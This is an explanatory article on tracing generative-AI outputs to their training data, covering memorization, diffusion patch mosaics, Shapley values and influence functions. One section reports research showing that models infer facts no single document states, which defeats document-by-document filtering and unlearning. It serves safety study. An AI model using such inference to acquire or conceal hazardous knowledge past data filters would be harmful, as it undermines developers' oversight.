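# Tracing AI outputs that draw on many small sources

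## What does it mean to trace an AI output to its sources?

A generative AI model is a program trained on text, images, audio or video to produce more material of the same kind. Most of the training material is work by people other than the developer, so people often want to know which works a given output came from. Researchers use the term training-data attribution for assigning responsibility for a model's output or behaviour to parts of its training data. This differs from data provenance, which is the record of where data came from and who holds rights in it. A developer could have a perfect record of every training file and still be unable to tell which files contributed to a particular sentence.

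### How training mixes the sources

A generative model is usually a neural network, a mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. These start out random. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains how they get their final values, using a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". The training program cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It feeds the network "There are few", and the network returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program compares these probabilities with the word Austen wrote, "people", and computes the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Language models commonly use the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token, so the loss is about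 3.9 if "people" got 2% and about 0.7 if it got 50%. From the loss the program calculates a gradient, a list of how the loss would change if each parameter went up slightly. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process through the rest of the text.

Another of the Office's examples is a line from a Lemony Snicket novel that begins "There are few sights sadder". That line pushes the same parameters towards "sights". Neither book has a compartment of its own in the network. What the model predicts after "There are few" is a compromise among all the passages that contain those words, and plenty that don't. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, write the aim of training as

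$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

where $z_1$ to $z_n$ are the training examples, $L$ is the loss, and $\hat{\theta}$ is the one set of parameters with the lowest average loss over all of them. Real training runs usually stop short of that minimum, but they do average over everything, and $n$ is enormous. FineWeb, a public collection of web text, holds up to 15 trillion tokens according to Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, who also point out that a model's parameters do not, by default, link back to the data.

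*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) explains that a training example need not be a complete work, because developers may break a long book into pieces and spread them over many examples. Anyone tracing an output therefore has to choose what unit of the training data to test as a source, such as one document, one image or everything by one person, and the answer can depend on that choice.

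To produce text, the software picks a token from the model's list of probabilities, adds it to the prompt and runs the network again. It can always pick the most likely token, or it can sample, which means drawing at random from the more likely ones. Sampling can produce different answers to the same prompt. Many image generators use diffusion instead. The developer adds random noise to captioned pictures and trains the network to predict that noise. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears.

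A model can combine what it has learned about, say, cats and oil paint into a picture unlike any in the training set. Cooper and Grimmelmann stress that it can also combine what it has learned into a copy of one particular training picture. The same process produces both, so knowing how it works is not enough to tell whether a given picture is a copy.

Some chatbots also search the web while answering and add what they find to the prompt. The software fetches these sources, so it can log them. It has no such log for sources that reached the model through training.

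### Four meanings of "where did this come from?"

Someone who asks where an output came from may only want to know whether it resembles something in the training data. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call a source that supports an output "corroborative" and distinguish three kinds of match: the same words, a paraphrase, and entailment, where the output follows logically from the source. Whether a source matches doesn't depend on which model produced the output, and a source can corroborate an output without having been in the training data.

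Under a stricter definition, a source counts only if the output would have been different without it. Worledge and colleagues call this "contributive" attribution, and it compares the model with one trained on everything except that source. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If a model trained without some document answers "at least 3,000 kilometres", the document contributed to the original answer. If it answers "3,475,000 metres", the document did not, because the content is the same. The size of such a change is the leave-one-out effect. Measuring it directly means training a new model for every source, which is impractical at scale, so most methods estimate it. They also tend to estimate a change in the loss rather than in the meaning, so a document can count as influential for making a wording more or less probable even if the meaning would have stayed the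 same.

Two further questions are whether an item was in the training data and whether the model now stores it. People confuse these because they often infer the first from the second. If a model can complete a passage word for word when given the first half, the passage was presumably in its training data. Memorization usually means that a model stores particular training sequences, so that it gives them unusually high probability. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a test of this on Meta's Llama 3, using Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 20%, and it gave each later word more than 90%.

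People still disagree about whether storage in this sense makes the model itself a copy. Google told the Office that the model contains no copy of the training data. The News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, replied that a model that can output near-identical text has the same effect as one that retains the original.

Finally, the question may be whether the output unlawfully copies a work. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) explains that infringement under US law requires that the material is protected expression (facts and ideas are not), that someone copied it, and that no exception such as fair use applies. Experiments on a model mainly provide evidence about whether copying occurred.

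These questions can have different answers for the same output. A model that recites a chapter of *Pride and Prejudice* has memorized a training document and produces text that matches it, but does not infringe copyright because the book is in the public domain. Haviv and colleagues note that a heavily reworded version of a modern novel can infringe if it takes the distinctive characters and plot, even though no exact-match test would detect it. The training examples that most resemble an output are also not always the ones that most influenced it. For images, *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that similarity-based methods often attribute poorly because they do not account for how the model behaves. Methods that estimate influence, meanwhile, sometimes flag training texts unrelated to the subject of the output.

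In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word from the first 25 tokens. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the passages. For these, a completion test would have suggested that the text was in the training data, but a search for exact copies would have found none.

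The researchers looked up a random selection of these survivors in the original data and found near-duplicates (sequences that match except for some changed words) every time. Other survivors were patterns a model could continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals. The 40% is a share of the passages the first models had memorized, which are not typical text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the set-up on the open model OLMo-2-1B and found that the memorized passages included many software licences and other boilerplate, which circulates in many slightly different versions.

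### Who needs the answers

Rights holders care about the legal question, and those who want payment also care about influence. Worledge and colleagues argue that a scheme for paying authors would have to find every significant contributor and give the same result when run twice. People who have had their data deleted under European privacy law want to know that it no longer affects the model's output. Worledge and colleagues also argue that an auditor who suspects memorization needs both an exact match and evidence that the matching text influenced the output.

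Developers mostly want tracing to help them fix a model. When it gives a wrong or toxic answer, they want to find the mislabelled or harmful examples behind it. *DebugLM* (2026) describes a way to build tracing into the model by training it to tag each response with the dataset it drew on. In the paper's comparison, a standard word-matching search traced 0% of the answers for WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, because the answers were too short to match on. The tags identify only the dataset, not the individual document.

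Safety researchers ask where misinformation or other harmful content entered a model, and whether a model that was supposed to unlearn dangerous text has done so. Researchers widely treat deleting the text and retraining from scratch as the gold standard for unlearning, but Liu and colleagues found that this did not always stop the model from producing the text.

How well any of these people can trace an output depends on what they can access. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) distinguish the developer, who has full access, from outsiders such as a data provider seeking compensation, who may only be able to send prompts. They tested whether an outsider could train a stand-in model on the same data and use it to estimate the attribution scores. The estimates were fairly close to the real scores when the stand-in belonged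 to the same family of network designs as the original model, but the method failed when it did not.

Their approach also assumes that the outsider can see the training data. When the data are hidden, the outsider usually resorts to membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text was in the training set. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish detailed summaries of their training data, but an author usually can't tell from a summary whether a particular book was included.

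### One source at a time

Tracing an output to its sources nearly always means asking about one source at a time. Zhu and Cangelosi define a data attribution method as a function that returns $n$ scores, one for each training example. Worledge and colleagues allow different clauses of a sentence to have different supporting sources, but they still score each pairing of a clause with a source separately. Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition of memorization, which Haviv and colleagues quote, requires a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of "that specific piece of training data". A copyright claim also compares the output with a particular work.

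A picture reproduced in Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) compares an image from a model trained on the art of 744 artists with the versions the model would have produced with each artist left out in turn. Zheng Dai, the study's lead author, argues in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) that if removing a piece of data leaves the output unchanged, that piece did not affect it, and that if the same is true of every other piece, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them. That may well be right about any single piece, but several pieces together could still have affected the output. For example, if two documents state the same fact, removing either one might change nothing even though removing both would change the output.

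A few lines of AI output can draw on many sources. In an invented example, someone asks a language model about the lighthouse at Skerrow Point. The model answers that the lamp was first lit in 1847, that its beam crossed the bay like "a slow white oar", and that the builders must have meant it for passing ships, not the village's own boats. The date appears in forty training documents, including guidebooks, encyclopedia entries and local history pages. The phrase about the oar comes from one memoir. The conclusion about the builders doesn't appear in any document, but it follows from a building record, which dates the lamp, and a parish register showing that the village had no boats until 1860.

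The date is repeated content: the same thing stands in many works. The conclusion is inferred content, which stands in no work but follows from several. The paragraph as a whole is assembled content, because its pieces come from different works. Recombination is the general name for producing an output like this one, whose content comes from many sources, none of which supplies a large share. The four questions give different results for each part of the paragraph:

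| | Lit in 1847 | "A slow white oar" | Meant for passing ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it match a training document? | Yes, forty | Yes, the memoir | No |
| Would it change without one document? | Almost certainly not | Probably | Perhaps, if that document is the register |
| Was it in the data, and does the model store it? | In the data; the model may store the date without storing any of the forty documents | In the data; stored, if the model reliably reproduces it | Not in the data as a statement |
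| Did it unlawfully copy a work? | No, a date is a fact | Doubtful, the phrase is very short | No, a conclusion is an idea |

Removing any one of the forty documents and retraining would probably not change the output, but removing all forty together would very likely make the date disappear from it. A text search for the conclusion finds nothing, and the building record and the register each look irrelevant until someone reads them together. A search for the document closest to the paragraph's wording would most likely turn up the memoir, which supplied only four words.

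## How do models make outputs from pieces of many sources?

Assembled content is easiest to study in images. For one simple kind of image generator, researchers can predict the model's output, often quite accurately, with a formula that uses the training pictures and the starting noise. For language models, the evidence comes from experiments, and some of the most striking ones concern inferred content.

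### Why a perfect diffusion model would only copy

The noisy pictures that developers use to train a diffusion model have the form

$$y = \sqrt{a_t}\,\varphi + \sqrt{1-a_t}\;\eta$$

where $\varphi$ is the training picture, $\eta$ is the noise, and $a_t$ falls from 1 (no noise) to 0 (nothing but noise). The network receives $y$ and has to estimate $\eta$. It can't get this exactly right every time, because several training pictures could have turned into the same $y$ with different noise. The estimate with the lowest average error is a weighted average over the whole training set, in which each picture's weight is the probability that $y$ came from it.

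Suppose there are only two training pictures and, after they are scaled by $\sqrt{a_t}$, their squared distances from $y$ are 1 and 2. If the noise variance $1-a_t$ is 0.5, the nearer picture gets 73% of the weight. If the variance is 0.1, it gets more than 99%.

Each step of generation moves the picture towards this weighted average while the noise level falls. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe how a training example gains weight as the picture drifts towards it, which pulls the picture closer still, until that example has all the weight and the output is a copy. Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, confirmed this for a related type of model, in which each pixel takes one of a few fixed values and noise switches it to another at random. When they generated pictures with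 the perfect solution, every final picture shared more than 98.8% of its pixels with the closest training picture.

A diffusion model that solved its training problem perfectly could not make anything new. Real models do make new pictures, so they must fall short of the perfect solution in some orderly way, or the results would be incoherent.

### Locality, equivariance and the patch mosaic

Kamb and Ganguli looked for the answer in convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole picture. This design limits what the network can compute in two ways. Locality means the network updates each pixel using only a window of pixels around it. Equivariance means the network treats all positions alike, so shifting the input picture shifts the output by the same amount. The researchers then worked out the best estimate a network could make within these limits.

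Equivariance by itself changes little, since the model could still produce only training pictures and shifted copies of them. Locality makes the real difference. If the top left corner of a picture has no access to the bottom right, the two corners can drift towards different training pictures. With locality alone, each window can match only the windows at the same position in the training pictures, but with both limits it can match a patch from anywhere in any of them. The direction in which the pixel at position $x$ should move is then

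$$s_t(x) = \sum_{p \in P} w_p\,\frac{\sqrt{a_t}\,p_0 - y_x}{1-a_t}, \qquad w_p = \frac{\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{\lVert y_{\Omega_x}-\sqrt{a_t}\,p\rVert^2}{2(1-a_t)}\right)}{\displaystyle\sum_{q\in P}\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{\lVert y_{\Omega_x}-\sqrt{a_t}\,q\rVert^2}{2(1-a_t)}\right)}$$

Here $y_x$ is the current value of the pixel, $y_{\Omega_x}$ is the window around it, and $P$ is the set of patches of the same size as the window, cut from every position in every training picture. The central pixel of patch $p$ is $p_0$, and its weight $w_p$ is larger when the patch resembles the window more closely. This is the same weighted average as before, with patches in place of whole pictures.

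The sum runs over the entire training set. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, which contain about 51 million patches. Each patch has some weight in every update of every pixel, although nearly all the weights are close to zero late in the process. Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, note that this makes the formula simple to understand but complicated to use. They wanted a simpler account of how distant pixels become related when each update is local. In the small models they tested, the relationship spread outwards over many steps, as a simple model of Brownian motion predicts.

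Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the picture settles as the noise reaches zero, each pixel has exactly the value of the central pixel of one training patch, the patch closest to the window around that pixel. They call the result a locally consistent patch mosaic.

There are far more possible mosaics than training pictures. If 100 training pictures are each cut into 16 squares, and each square of a new picture is filled with the matching square from any of the 100, there are $100^{16}$, or $10^{32}$, possible results. Only 100 of them reproduce a training picture. If the squares could also change position, there would be $1{,}600^{16}$, or about $10^{51}$.

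In the theory, the patches overlap, unlike the separate tiles assumed in these figures. Every pixel is at the centre of its own patch, so the choice made for one pixel restricts the choices for its neighbours. Kamb and Ganguli illustrate this with a training set of two pictures, one all black and one all white, and windows of 3 by 3 pixels. A perfect model could produce only those two pictures, but the local model can produce many black-and-white patterns, as long as every pixel has the majority colour of its window.

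In a one-dimensional version, a ring of 16 black or white pixels has 65,536 possible patterns. If the windows are three pixels wide, the majority rule requires each pixel to have at least one neighbour of its own colour, and only 2,206 patterns satisfy that. For longer rings, each added pixel multiplies the number of permitted patterns by about 1.6, whereas without the rule the number would double. Overlap between windows therefore rules out most combinations, but the number that two training pictures permit still grows exponentially with the length of the ring.

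In principle, the theory gives a source for every pixel, but these sources are of limited use for tracing. The patch that matches a pixel at the end is only the nearest one, and the whole sum shaped the picture up to that point. The windows are also tiny by then (less than about 5 pixels across in the networks that Kamb and Ganguli measured), and many photographs may contain nearly the same 5-pixel patch of sky or skin. In the black-and-white example, every black pixel traces back to the black picture, but the pattern, which is the only thing a viewer would notice, comes from neither picture.

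### How well the theory fits real networks

Kamb and Ganguli tested the formula on two convolutional designs, ResNet and U-Net, which they trained on handwritten digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs and celebrity faces. They gave the formula and the trained network the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures. They took only the window size at each stage from the trained network, and this size shrinks as the noise falls. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) presents a similar, independently developed patch-based account and also reports that the best patch size shrinks as the noise falls.

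Fit was measured by $r^2$, roughly the share of the variation in pixel values that the prediction accounts for. The median was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best-matched network on each dataset, and as low as 0.89 for other combinations of network and dataset. The formula also reproduced particular mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. The windows are so small at the end that one part of the picture can turn into a trouser leg without any information about how many legs there already are.

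For faces, the version of the theory in which patches stay in their original positions fitted the U-Net better than the version in which they can move. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that this is because eyes and mouths are in much the same place in every photograph, and the U-Net can use the edges of the picture to determine each pixel's position.

Many image generators also contain attention layers, which let each part of a picture draw on every other part. This breaks the theory's assumption of locality, so its predictions should be less accurate. On 100 pictures from a CIFAR-10 model with attention, the theory's median $r^2$ was about 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that only copies training pictures. In the largest group of pictures, the model had turned something close to the predicted mosaic into a recognizable object, often by separating a foreground shape and smoothing the background,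 a step for which Kamb and Ganguli have no formula. Others were either incoherent and much like the mosaic or coherent and little like it. Kamb and Ganguli kept to simple datasets because models of more complex pictures need attention and other components that the theory leaves out.

Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026) ran a harder test in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*. They compared several formulas with a standard diffusion network, again starting from the same noise. They also included a second trained network of a different design to show how close a prediction could get.

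| Prediction for CIFAR-10 pictures | $r^2$ |
|---|---|
| Perfect solution, which copies training pictures | −0.14 |
| Kamb and Ganguli, patches from any position | 0.66 |
| Linear filter | 0.72 |
| Niedoba and colleagues, best patch formula | 0.76 |
| Second trained network | 0.93 |

Kamb and Ganguli's patch formula does far better than copying but slightly worse than a linear filter, a classical method for removing noise. Even the best patch formula beats the filter only narrowly. The filter works without patches, using only the training set's average picture and its covariance, a table of how the values of each pair of pixels vary together.

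In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026), Levine and Weiss prove that if two training sets have the same average and covariance, models limited to linear filtering will generate the same distribution of pictures from both. They trained one such model on celebrity photographs, used it to generate new faces, and trained a second model only on those faces. Starting from the same noise, the two models produced very similar pictures. Every training picture contributes to an average, so nobody can trace a part of the output to any one of them.

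Trained networks behave similarly. Niedoba and colleagues cite earlier findings that separately trained diffusion models often produce nearly identical pictures from the same noise, even when they share no training pictures, as long as both training sets come from the same larger collection. Either account could explain this, because two large samples from one collection will have nearly the same averages and many of the same small patches. The similarity between models also fits attribution decay, the finding that outputs depend less on any single unit as the training set grows. The gap between 0.76 and 0.93 means neither patches nor averages fully describe what a standard network does.

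### Disputes about where the novelty comes from

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to the network's design, but Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, attribute it to the training images. Nearby pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, so even a linear filter with no built-in windows does best when it relies mostly on a pixel's neighbours. Specialized datasets with other correlations produce very different patterns of influence between pixels. If they are right, which pixels affect which others depends on the training set as a whole, so changing that set would change both the pieces available and how the model combines them.

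Levine and Weiss think neither explanation is enough. They trained U-Nets on the same 1,000 faces and changed one setting at a time. The standard version, which has three pooling layers that shrink the picture inside the network, produced new and fairly realistic faces. A version with four pooling layers, and so larger windows, mostly copied training faces, while a version with two produced distorted faces. Reducing the number of channels (the parallel filters in each layer) made the faces blurry without changing the window size. Since the data stayed the same, the data alone can't explain these differences, and neither can window size. They conclude that a model produces good new pictures only when its design suits the data. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) adds that the training procedure matters too, because the design determines which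 functions a network can represent and the procedure selects one of them.

There may also be a stage of noise removal at which no purely local update can work. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions*, a conference talk, reported tests on handwritten digits that support this and place the stage in a narrow transition between an early and a late phase.

Bechara and colleagues extended the patch formula to their models in which each pixel takes one of a few fixed values, weighting each patch by how many of its pixels differ from the window. For CIFAR-10 pictures reduced to eight values per pixel, the formula and the trained network gave the same most likely value 92% of the time with 3-by-3 windows and 82% of the time with 7-by-7 windows. The researchers attribute the drop to how few of the possible patches appear in the training data. Their 5,000 training pictures contain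 about five million patches, but there are 134 million possible 3-by-3 patches and about $10^{44}$ possible 7-by-7 ones. Most of the larger windows the network encounters have no close match in the training set, so it has to do something other than look up patches.

They found a clearer departure in masked diffusion, which hides some values completely and leaves the rest unchanged. Here the perfect local solution counts only the training patches that exactly match everything visible, and it gives no answer when none do. Trained networks still gave sensible answers, and a formula that also gave some weight to near matches usually predicted them much better. So near matches can affect the result even when a training patch matches exactly.

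How much a model mixes its sources also varies from picture to picture. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2026) shows that the same model can copy where training examples are sparse and blend where they are dense. Merger and Goldt also found that a model memorizes a category more strongly when its pictures differ more from one another, because each picture then has fewer close neighbours. An output on an unusual subject is therefore more likely to have a single traceable source than one on a common subject.

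### Facts that no training document states

Language models assemble text from pieces too, and can complete some memorized passages by drawing on near-duplicates. When a model infers a statement, the training data doesn't contain that statement in any wording, so there is no piece to look for.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could learn a fact this way. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, meaning they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of new documents. Each document gave the distance or compass direction between a real city and a place with an invented name, such as "City 50337". In one, City 50337 is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. That places it somewhere on a huge circle around Sydney, so identifying it as Paris requires combining several such documents.

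The researchers left out every real city within 2,000 kilometres of the hidden one, so that no document could reveal the answer by naming a nearby city. They also added small errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had already memorized. They used five hidden cities, with 5,045 training examples each, and trained ten models, each with its own set of invented names.

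When the researchers asked which city the invented name stood for, the models gave the right answer 56% of the time on average. The researchers also asked which food people commonly eat there, with foods from neighbouring countries as the wrong answers, and the models gave the right food an average probability of 57%. The fine-tuning documents mention no food, so the models had to combine the hidden location with what they had learned in their original training. The answer therefore depends on both the 5,045 examples and whatever data GPT-3.5 learned from about where Sydney is and what people eat in France.

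Four other tasks tested different kinds of hidden fact. In one, the documents recorded flips of a biased coin, and the model was asked whether the coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models often chose the wrong answer when asked directly, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave "80%" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin. The researchers could tell from these probabilities alone which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

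In another task, each training example gave one input and output of an arithmetic function named with a random string of letters. After training, the models could write out the definitions of most of the simple functions, including $x + 883$, but struggled with more complicated ones. In a separate task, the documents didn't name the hidden functions, and the models did poorly, though still better than chance.

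The researchers also put up to 200 of the documents into GPT-3.5's prompt, without fine-tuning it, and asked the same questions. The model had to answer without reasoning step by step, and it essentially failed on the cities and the coins. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had worked out the hidden facts during training, rather than recalling the documents and piecing them together when asked.

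These results come from old models and artificial data. Treutlein and colleagues built each dataset around the fact they wanted the model to learn, whereas ordinary training data contain many irrelevant documents. They thought models of the time were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both, and current models are far more capable than either.

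Later experiments found that models can also infer things about their own behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports on a study in which researchers trained models to make choices that fitted a tendency, such as always taking the risky option. In some cases the models could then describe the tendency, for example by answering "I am risky", though they had been trained only to act on it. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reviews research in which training on a narrow subject changed a model's behaviour in general. Some of these studies used harmful training material, such as bad financial advice. Others used material that looked innocent, and after such training one model began to behave in general as though it were living in the 19th century.

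### Why checking documents one at a time is not enough

A developer might try to keep a dangerous fact or an unwanted trait out of a model by inspecting every training document and deleting the ones that contain it. Removing explicit statements is worthwhile, but the model could still infer the fact from the remaining documents together, even if none of them states it.

The coins show why. A head is slightly more likely from the 80% coin than from the 70% coin, by a factor of 8/7, so seeing one should raise the odds in favour of the 80% coin by about 14%. A tail should lower them by a third. Someone who inspects a document that records one flip will rightly conclude that it reveals almost nothing. But 80 heads and 20 tails together multiply the odds by

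$$\left(\tfrac{8}{7}\right)^{80}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{20} \approx 13$$

None of the hundred documents contains the answer, so an inspector has no reason to pick out any of them. A stricter rule that deleted every document containing any evidence for the answer would delete all hundred. In real training data, this rule would remove much ordinary material, because routine facts about geography or laboratory practice are evidence for many other things.

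Inspecting documents in groups helps only if the inspector chooses the right groups. The 25,225 training examples in the city experiment form about 318 million pairs, and checking every pair would still miss a conclusion that needs three documents, or 122. Automated reviewers can read many documents at once, and a current model that reasons step by step could probably identify Paris from a few distances, but only if it were given the right ones.

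What a model learns from a document can also depend on other documents. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which models absorbed more from sources that the rest of the training data had shown to be reliable than from unreliable ones. Someone who reads a false statement by itself can judge that it is false, but can't tell how much it will affect the model. Earlier training also matters. A model that had never learned where Sydney is would learn much less from the distances to City 50337.

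The alternative is to test the model after training. This can detect inferred facts however the model acquired them, but the tester has to think of the right question, and one attempt may not be enough. The models that had learned about City 50337 failed to name it 44% of the time, and those trained on the coins often gave the wrong answer even when their probabilities showed that they had learned something about the bias. Treutlein and colleagues add that a model can use a fact it has inferred without ever stating it.

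## Why can a source matter when removing it changes nothing?

In the lighthouse example, the model learned the date from forty documents. Removing any one of them would almost certainly have no measured effect, because the other thirty-nine would still give the date.

### Removing one source or several

Let $N$ be the set of all sources, and let $v(S)$ measure how strongly a model trained only on the sources in $S$ produces a given output. It could be the probability of a sentence, for instance. In the examples below, $v(S)$ is simply 1 if the model produces the output and 0 if it doesn't. The leave-one-out effect of source $i$ is

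$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

where $N \setminus \{i\}$ means every source except $i$. The leave-group-out effect of a group $G$ is

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus G)$$

The model needs two facts to conclude that the lighthouse was meant for passing ships. For simplicity, suppose that only documents A and B give the date of the lamp (fragment X), and only document C, the parish register, shows when the village first had boats (fragment Y). The model then reaches the conclusion if its training data include C and at least one of A and B. Of the eight possible training sets, only {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C} meet this condition.

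Removing either A or B alone changes nothing, because the other still supplies the date. If C is removed, the model no longer reaches the conclusion. The leave-one-out effects of A, B and C are therefore 0, 0 and 1. Removing A and B together also prevents the conclusion, so their joint effect is 1. Anyone relying on the leave-one-out effects would name C as the only source, although a model trained on C alone would never reach the conclusion.

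What A adds depends on what else is in the training data. It adds nothing if B and C are already there, but everything if only C is. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, argue that the value of a training example is therefore a function of its context, which no single number can express. They analyse a simplified dataset of equal groups of interchangeable examples, where the model can learn what a group teaches from any one of its examples. If every group has at least two members, every example has a leave-one-out effect of exactly zero.

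The same thing happens in a real but tiny neural network. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) describes a network trained on eight points, in four clusters, to separate red from blue. Removing one point from a cluster with others in it did not move the boundary between the colours. Only a point alone in its cluster had a leave-one-out effect.

### The Shapley value

The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different measure in 1951, as a way to divide the gains of a group of people who had worked together. Applied to training data, it works as follows. The sources join the training set one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in $v$ when it joins. The Shapley value is a source's average credit over all the orders in which the sources could join. Three sources have six orders:

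| Order of joining | Source that completes the output |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C completes the output in four of the six orders, and A and B in one each. Their Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. For $n$ sources, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

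The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the sources in $S$ join before $i$. For A, only the set {C} contributes, and its fraction is $1!\,1!/3! = 1/6$.

If forty documents gave the date instead of two, C's share would be 40/41 and each of the forty would get 1/1,640, which is tiny but not zero.

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, introduced this use of the Shapley value partly because leave-one-out effects don't meet their conditions for valuing data fairly. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shapley Values for Attributing Global Properties of Diffusion Models*, list four conditions and note that only the Shapley value satisfies all four. Sources that always add the same amount get equal credit, and a source that never adds anything gets none. A source's credit for the sum of two measures of the model equals the sum of its credits for each. The credits of all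 the sources sum to the total effect of the training data, which matters most to people who want to divide a payment.

The shares depend on what counts as one source. If the same person wrote A and B, and the analysis treats everything by one person as a single source, there are only two sources and both are necessary. Each gets 1/2, so C's share falls from 2/3 to 1/2 even though the documents and the model have not changed.

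### Redundancy and complementarity

Sources are redundant when one can take another's place, and complementary when each is useful only together with the others. The example above has some of both, since A and B are redundant with each other and complementary to C. The difference is easier to see with three sources that all play the same role:

| Sources the output needs | Effect of removing one | Effect of removing two | Shapley value of each |
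|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Any two of the three | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

The three leave-one-out effects add up to 0 when any one source is enough, and to 3 when all three are necessary. The training data as a whole produced one output in both cases, so leave-one-out effects are a poor way to divide credit for it. The Shapley values always add up to 1, but they are the same in every row, so you can't tell from them how the sources work together. A developer who wants to get rid of the output needs to know this, because deleting any one source is enough if the model needs all three, but the developer has to delete them all if any one would do.

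Looking at both scores helps distinguish irrelevant sources from redundant ones, because an irrelevant source scores zero on both while a redundant one has a positive Shapley value. But the two scores aren't always enough. The first two rows of the table have the same leave-one-out effects and Shapley values, and differ only in the effect of removing two sources.

*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) makes a similar criticism, but studies whole AI models instead of training data. It proves that when two models always respond identically, each gets a positive Shapley value even though either could replace the other. This is a fault when the Shapley value is used to detect redundancy, but the condition about equal contributors requires it when the value is used to divide credit.

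### Influence functions add up single scores

All these measures require retraining. An influence function is a formula that uses only the finished model to estimate the effect of removing training data. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s, and its derivation shows what it leaves out.

The idea is to fade a group out gradually instead of deleting it. Each of the $n$ training examples has a weight of $1/n$ in the average loss. Give the examples in group $G$ an extra weight $\epsilon$:

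$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left\{ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\sum_{i\in G} L(z_i,\theta) \right\}$$

Setting $\epsilon$ to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to $-1/n$ cancels the group's weight completely, which is the same as retraining without it. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every $\epsilon$

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\sum_{i\in G}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

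Differentiating this equation with respect to $\epsilon$, and then setting $\epsilon$ to 0, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} + \sum_{i\in G} g_i = 0$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$'s loss in the original model, and $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient of the average loss changes as the parameters move. Solving for the rate of change gives $-H^{-1}\sum_{i\in G} g_i$. The influence function assumes that this rate stays constant all the way to $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the estimated change in the parameters is

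$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac1n\sum_{i\in G} H^{-1}g_i$$

To find the effect on an output, choose a target $f(\theta)$, such as the model's loss on that output. If $f$ also changes at a constant rate,

$$\Delta f \approx \frac1n\sum_{i\in G}\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}g_i$$

When $f$ is a loss, a positive result means that removing the group makes the output less likely.

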